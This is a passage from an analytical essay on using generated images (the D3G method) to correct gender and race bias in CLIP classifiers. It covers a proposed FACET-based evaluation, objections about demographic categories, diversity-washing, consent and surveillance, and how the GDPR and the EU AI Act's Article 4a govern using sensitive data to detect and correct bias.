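| C | 20 generated pictures per class, 10 of men and 10 of women |
| D | 20 retrieved photos per class, with no selection by gender |
| E | 20 retrieved photos per class, 10 of men and 10 of women |
| F | Gender directions removed from the class vectors |
| G | Gender directions removed from the photo embeddings with SPD |

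Comparing conditions B and C would show whether demographic variety helps, which Hickmon's test could not. Comparing C and E would show whether generated pictures are better than real ones. Repeating the four picture conditions with ten new sets of pictures would show how much the results depend on chance.

To keep chance differences from counting as bias, the test could use the first half of the photos to record which gender unmodified CLIP recognises more often in each class. The gap in the second half would then be

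G = (1/K) Σₖ sₖ [Rₖ(men) − Rₖ(women)]

where Rₖ is recall for class k, and sₖ is +1 if CLIP favoured men in the first half and −1 if it favoured women. A gap that arose by chance is as likely to reverse as to persist, so such gaps would average out to about zero. The results should also include recall for each gender, so that readers can see whether a gap narrowed because one group got worse.

If the second half has 50 men and 50 women per class and recall is 50%, the gap in a single class has a standard error of 10 points. Averaging the gap over 52 classes reduces the error to 1.4 points. The error for the difference between two methods would usually be smaller still, because both would classify most photos the same way. That may be just precise enough to detect an improvement as small as SPD's. The same design would work for age and skin tone, but not for race, which FACET doesn't record.

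Generating pictures would be justified if C narrowed the gap more than E and F did, and if C did not lower recall for either gender. If C and E did equally well, generation would still be useful for combinations of race, age, gender and profession where a search finds too few photos.

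## Race categories, consent and the law

Some objections to generated pictures would remain even if the pictures beat every alternative on FACET. These objections concern who decides which groups exist, whether pictures can stand in for people who had no say in them, and how others will use a better classifier. The choice also has practical consequences in the EU, where developers must consider synthetic data before they use sensitive data about real people to correct bias.

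### Who is missing from the list of groups

D3G can only generate pictures of groups that someone has listed. Its longest race list has the same seven entries as FairFace, with none for someone with a Black mother and a White father or for Indigenous peoples such as the Māori. Its gender prompts cover only men and women, which leaves out people who are neither. FairFace gives each face a single race, so a test that relies on its labels can't measure how well a classifier does for people of mixed race.

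Whitney and Norman (2024) point out in *Real Risks of Fake Data* that race and gender are social categories, so a label based on appearance can conflict with how the person identifies. They also warn that sorting people by visible gender can reinforce norms that already exclude some of them.

A longer list of demographic categories helps only up to a point. Combining seven races, two genders and nine age bands takes 126 prompts per profession. Adding every pair of races and a non-binary option raises that to 756. The pictures would be easy to generate but hard to check, since FairFace has no label for someone who is half Latino and half East Asian. Non-binary people have no particular look, so a generator asked for a non-binary doctor would probably produce a stereotype.

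People whom the prompts leave out may still benefit from D3G's averaging. Suppose a class has pictures of two groups, the groups' pictures have a similarity of 0.8 to each other, and a photo of a mixed-race woman falls exactly midway between them. Her photo has a similarity of 1 to the average and 0.95 to the pictures of either group. Real photos won't fall exactly midway between groups, and the argument doesn't apply to a group whose appearance or dress lies outside the range of the generated pictures.

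The main reply to this objection is that nobody can measure a disparity without categories. Van Bekkum (2024), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, gives the example of an agency that looks for students who falsely claim to live away from home. Its software uses their age, type of education and distance from their parents' house. Any of these could act as a proxy for ethnicity, and the agency can find out only by comparing them with the students' ethnicity. Van Bekkum based the example on a real Dutch audit, in which the auditors lacked such data and had to test for bias against groups outside the legally protected categories.

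CLIP also needs no gender label to classify a doctor, but researchers know that it misses more women only because annotators recorded which doctors looked like women. Some tools search for groups with unusual results without using protected characteristics, but someone still has to work out who is in the groups they find.

The categories used for testing don't have to match those in the prompts, however. A developer could generate people with varied skin tones, hair and builds without naming a race, then test the classifier on people who described themselves and could choose several categories or none. Van Bekkum knows of no established best practice on whether ethnicity labels should come from the person or from fixed criteria, and considers both compatible with human rights. For a classifier that reacts to appearance, labels based on how others perceive a person better explain its errors,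 while self-declared labels show which communities the errors affect.

### Diversity-washing and consent

Whitney and Norman use the term "diversity-washing" for synthetic data that only superficially answers criticism of a dataset's representation. They encountered the problem when one of them made synthetic faces to test facial recognition software. The commercial tool Synthesis.AI had settings for race, gender, age, hair and pose. With race randomised, it produced a set that had equal numbers of men and women and looked diverse at first, but most of the people were White. The software lacked variations for Asian people, Middle Eastern people and Black women.

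Whitney and Norman's other example is FaceSynthetics, a Microsoft dataset of 100,000 computer-generated faces, all derived from 511 scans of real people. Only 30 of the scans were of Black men, and there were even fewer of Black women and of Hispanic, Arab and Indian people. Changing the hair, expression and clothes produces more pictures of a group without adding more of its members, a result they call "statistical diversity without representational diversity".

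D3G's demographic prompts are open to the same criticism. With one prompt for each of seven races, the requests are balanced even if the generated faces are stereotyped or look alike. A developer who cited that balance as evidence of fairness would be diversity-washing. Accuracy for each group on photos of real people would be much better evidence.

Whitney and Norman's second concern is consent. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has made companies that collected data deceptively delete both the data and the models they trained on it. These cases often depend on showing that people did not consent. Synthetic data can make such a case harder to bring by hiding whose photos a model learned from. In D3G, the photos that trained SDXL influence the generated pictures of doctors, and those pictures influence the class vector. But an average of a few dozen embeddings doesn't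 reveal whose photos SDXL learned from. Because SDXL's training data is unpublished, people can't check whether their own photos are in it.

A defender of D3G could reply that generated faces spare real people from having their photos taken, collected and labelled. Whitney and Norman accept part of this. They turned to synthetic faces themselves because they couldn't get representative photos, and they note that collecting data on marginalised groups makes those groups more visible to institutions that may harm them. Collecting real faces to improve diversity has also caused consent problems. IBM was sued under Illinois's biometric privacy law because its "Diversity in Faces" dataset used people's public images without their written consent.

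The reply is a stronger argument against retrieving photos than against using no pictures at all. Retrieved photos show particular people who never agreed to represent their profession or race. A generated picture of a doctor usually doesn't, although image generators sometimes reproduce their training photos. D3G also needs photos of real people for testing and for setting the text weight, so a developer still has to collect photos of some people, though fewer.

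Whitney and Norman propose that the groups concerned create synthetic data about themselves. For D3G, that could mean paying Black women who work as doctors to write the prompts and reject pictures that misrepresent them. This would give them a say in how the classifier represents them, though the people whose photos trained the generator would still have no say. Developers could also record the generator's version, the prompts and the random seeds, so that they could rebuild or withdraw a class vector if a court ruled against the use of the generator's training data.

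### Better recognition for harmful uses

People don't always benefit when a classifier recognises them. Suppose the police use CLIP to find journalists in footage of a protest attended by 100 male and 100 female journalists, and it recognises 90 of the men and 60 of the women. A correction that raises the number of women recognised to 90 would close the accuracy gap and raise worst-group accuracy by 30 percentage points, but it would also put 30 more women under surveillance. Whitney and Norman warn that synthetic data can lend legitimacy to facial recognition by seeming to settle the question of bias.

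Inaccuracy is a poor safeguard, though, because errors also harm people. Whitney and Norman describe how the FTC acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over facial recognition that falsely flagged people in certain protected groups as likely to commit crimes. Fewer false matches would have spared some of those people from being wrongly flagged. A classifier that works badly for one group can miss the people its user is looking for and flag others by mistake, so its errors don't reliably protect the group. The objection is therefore a better argument for restricting harmful uses than for leaving the classifier biased.

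D3G's larger gains came from guessing people's race, a use that EU law restricts. The AI Act bans systems that categorise individuals by using biometric data, such as facial features, to infer certain sensitive characteristics. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 28*, these include race, religious beliefs and sexual orientation, but not gender or age. A product that used D3G to sort people by race from their faces could therefore be illegal. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains, the ban doesn't cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, so it probably wouldn't stop a developer from labelling test photos by race to check for bias.

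### What EU law allows in December 2026

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits using "special categories" of personal data. These include racial or ethnic origin, religion, disability and sexual orientation, but not gender or age. A developer can therefore compare accuracy for male and female doctors under the GDPR's ordinary rules, but needs an exception to compare it by race. Labels that software infers from a face may also count as special category data.

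Explicit consent is one exception, but van Bekkum notes that it is often invalid because the organisation has too much power over the person it asks. Article 10(5) of the AI Act created another, which let providers (the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market) use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. It covered only high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment, and was due to apply from August 2026.

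The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, deleted Article 10(5) before it took effect and moved its conditions to a new Article 4a. The change entered into force on 27 July 2026, and the new article already applies. It extends the exception to providers of other AI systems and models, and to deployers, the organisations that use AI systems.

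The extension matters for systems like the Dutch dating app Breeze, which the Netherlands' human rights institute had told to adjust its algorithm to prevent discrimination. Dating apps aren't on the high-risk list, so Article 10(5) would not have let Breeze use the sensitive data it needed, but Article 4a can. Article 4a could also cover a photo library that uses CLIP to label professions, which probably isn't a high-risk system either.

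The European Commission's draft proposed a looser standard than the final law, replacing "strictly necessary" with "necessary" for high-risk systems and "necessary and proportionate" for the rest. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the EU's data protection bodies recommended restoring strict necessity for everyone and limiting the wider exception to serious risks. The final text requires strict necessity throughout. Outside the rules for high-risk providers, the exception covers only bias likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

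For now, Article 4a mostly grants a permission without imposing a matching duty. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias and correct it from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. For everyone else, Article 4a explicitly creates no obligation to look for bias.

A developer also needs one of the GDPR's general grounds for processing personal data. Van Bekkum, writing before the Omnibus, considered a legal obligation the most plausible ground. A developer with no duty to correct bias seems unable to use that ground and might have to rely on "legitimate interests" instead. People would then have a right to object to the use of their data, and if many did, the remaining data might no longer be representative.

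### What a developer would have to show

Suppose a company wants to use race labels to find and correct errors in a CLIP-based profession classifier. Article 4a sets six conditions, and the company has to meet all of them:

| Condition | What it could mean for the company |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can't do the job effectively | Evidence that generated pictures and data without race labels are not enough |
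| Limits on reuse, state-of-the-art security and pseudonymisation | Codes in place of names, and technical barriers to using the labels for anything else |
| Strict, documented control of access | A log of who used the data, and confidentiality duties for those people |
| No transfer to other parties or access by them | Tests on its own systems, with no public release of the labels |
| Deletion once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | A fixed deletion date, and no archive for testing later models |
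| Written reasons | A record of why it needed the race labels and why other data would not do |

Photos are hard to pseudonymise because a face can identify someone without a name. But a test of D3G needs only each photo's embedding, correct profession and group label, so the company could compute the embeddings once and then delete the photos. The embeddings may still be personal data.

Strict necessity also limits how much data the company can use. Van Bekkum concludes from EU case law that the company must define its purpose precisely and choose the least intrusive measure that works, and suggests using a sample where that is enough. If recall is 80% in one group and 70% in another, the company would need about 290 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That could justify using about 2,000 photos per profession for seven race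 groups, but not millions.

Article 10(5) had another limit. Van Bekkum read it as covering bias in the datasets used for development, but not bias encoded in the model itself. This limit may still apply to providers of high-risk systems, because Article 4a keeps the link to the same rules for them. D3G corrects errors that CLIP learned from OpenAI's data, so a provider might have to argue that its own test data are part of the problem. Article 4a's wording for other developers and for deployers refers to bias more generally.

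The condition on synthetic data bears most directly on D3G. Article 4a doesn't specify what proof a developer needs, and the proof required may differ between detecting bias and correcting it. For detection, a developer could cite the study of skin lesion classifiers as evidence that generated images can give a wrong estimate of a gap. For correction, a developer could try D3G first, and if the generated pictures closed most of a gap, it might struggle to justify using sensitive data to close the rest.

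But to find out whether the generated pictures had closed the gap, a company would need photos of real people with race labels, so it would be using sensitive data to show that it needs sensitive data. It could reduce this problem by treating detection and correction separately. It would measure the gap with a small sample of real people and first try to correct it with generated pictures. It would then use the sample again to check the result, and seek more sensitive data only if a substantial gap remained.

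Generating pictures can also involve sensitive data. D3G uses an existing generator, but a developer might fine-tune one on photos labelled by race. Van Bekkum thinks the exception could cover the real sample that a developer needs to create synthetic data. The legal status of the resulting pictures is less clear. The AI Act seems to treat synthetic data as anonymous, but under the GDPR a picture is anonymous only if nobody can link it to a real person. A generated picture that reproduces a training photo would fail that test.
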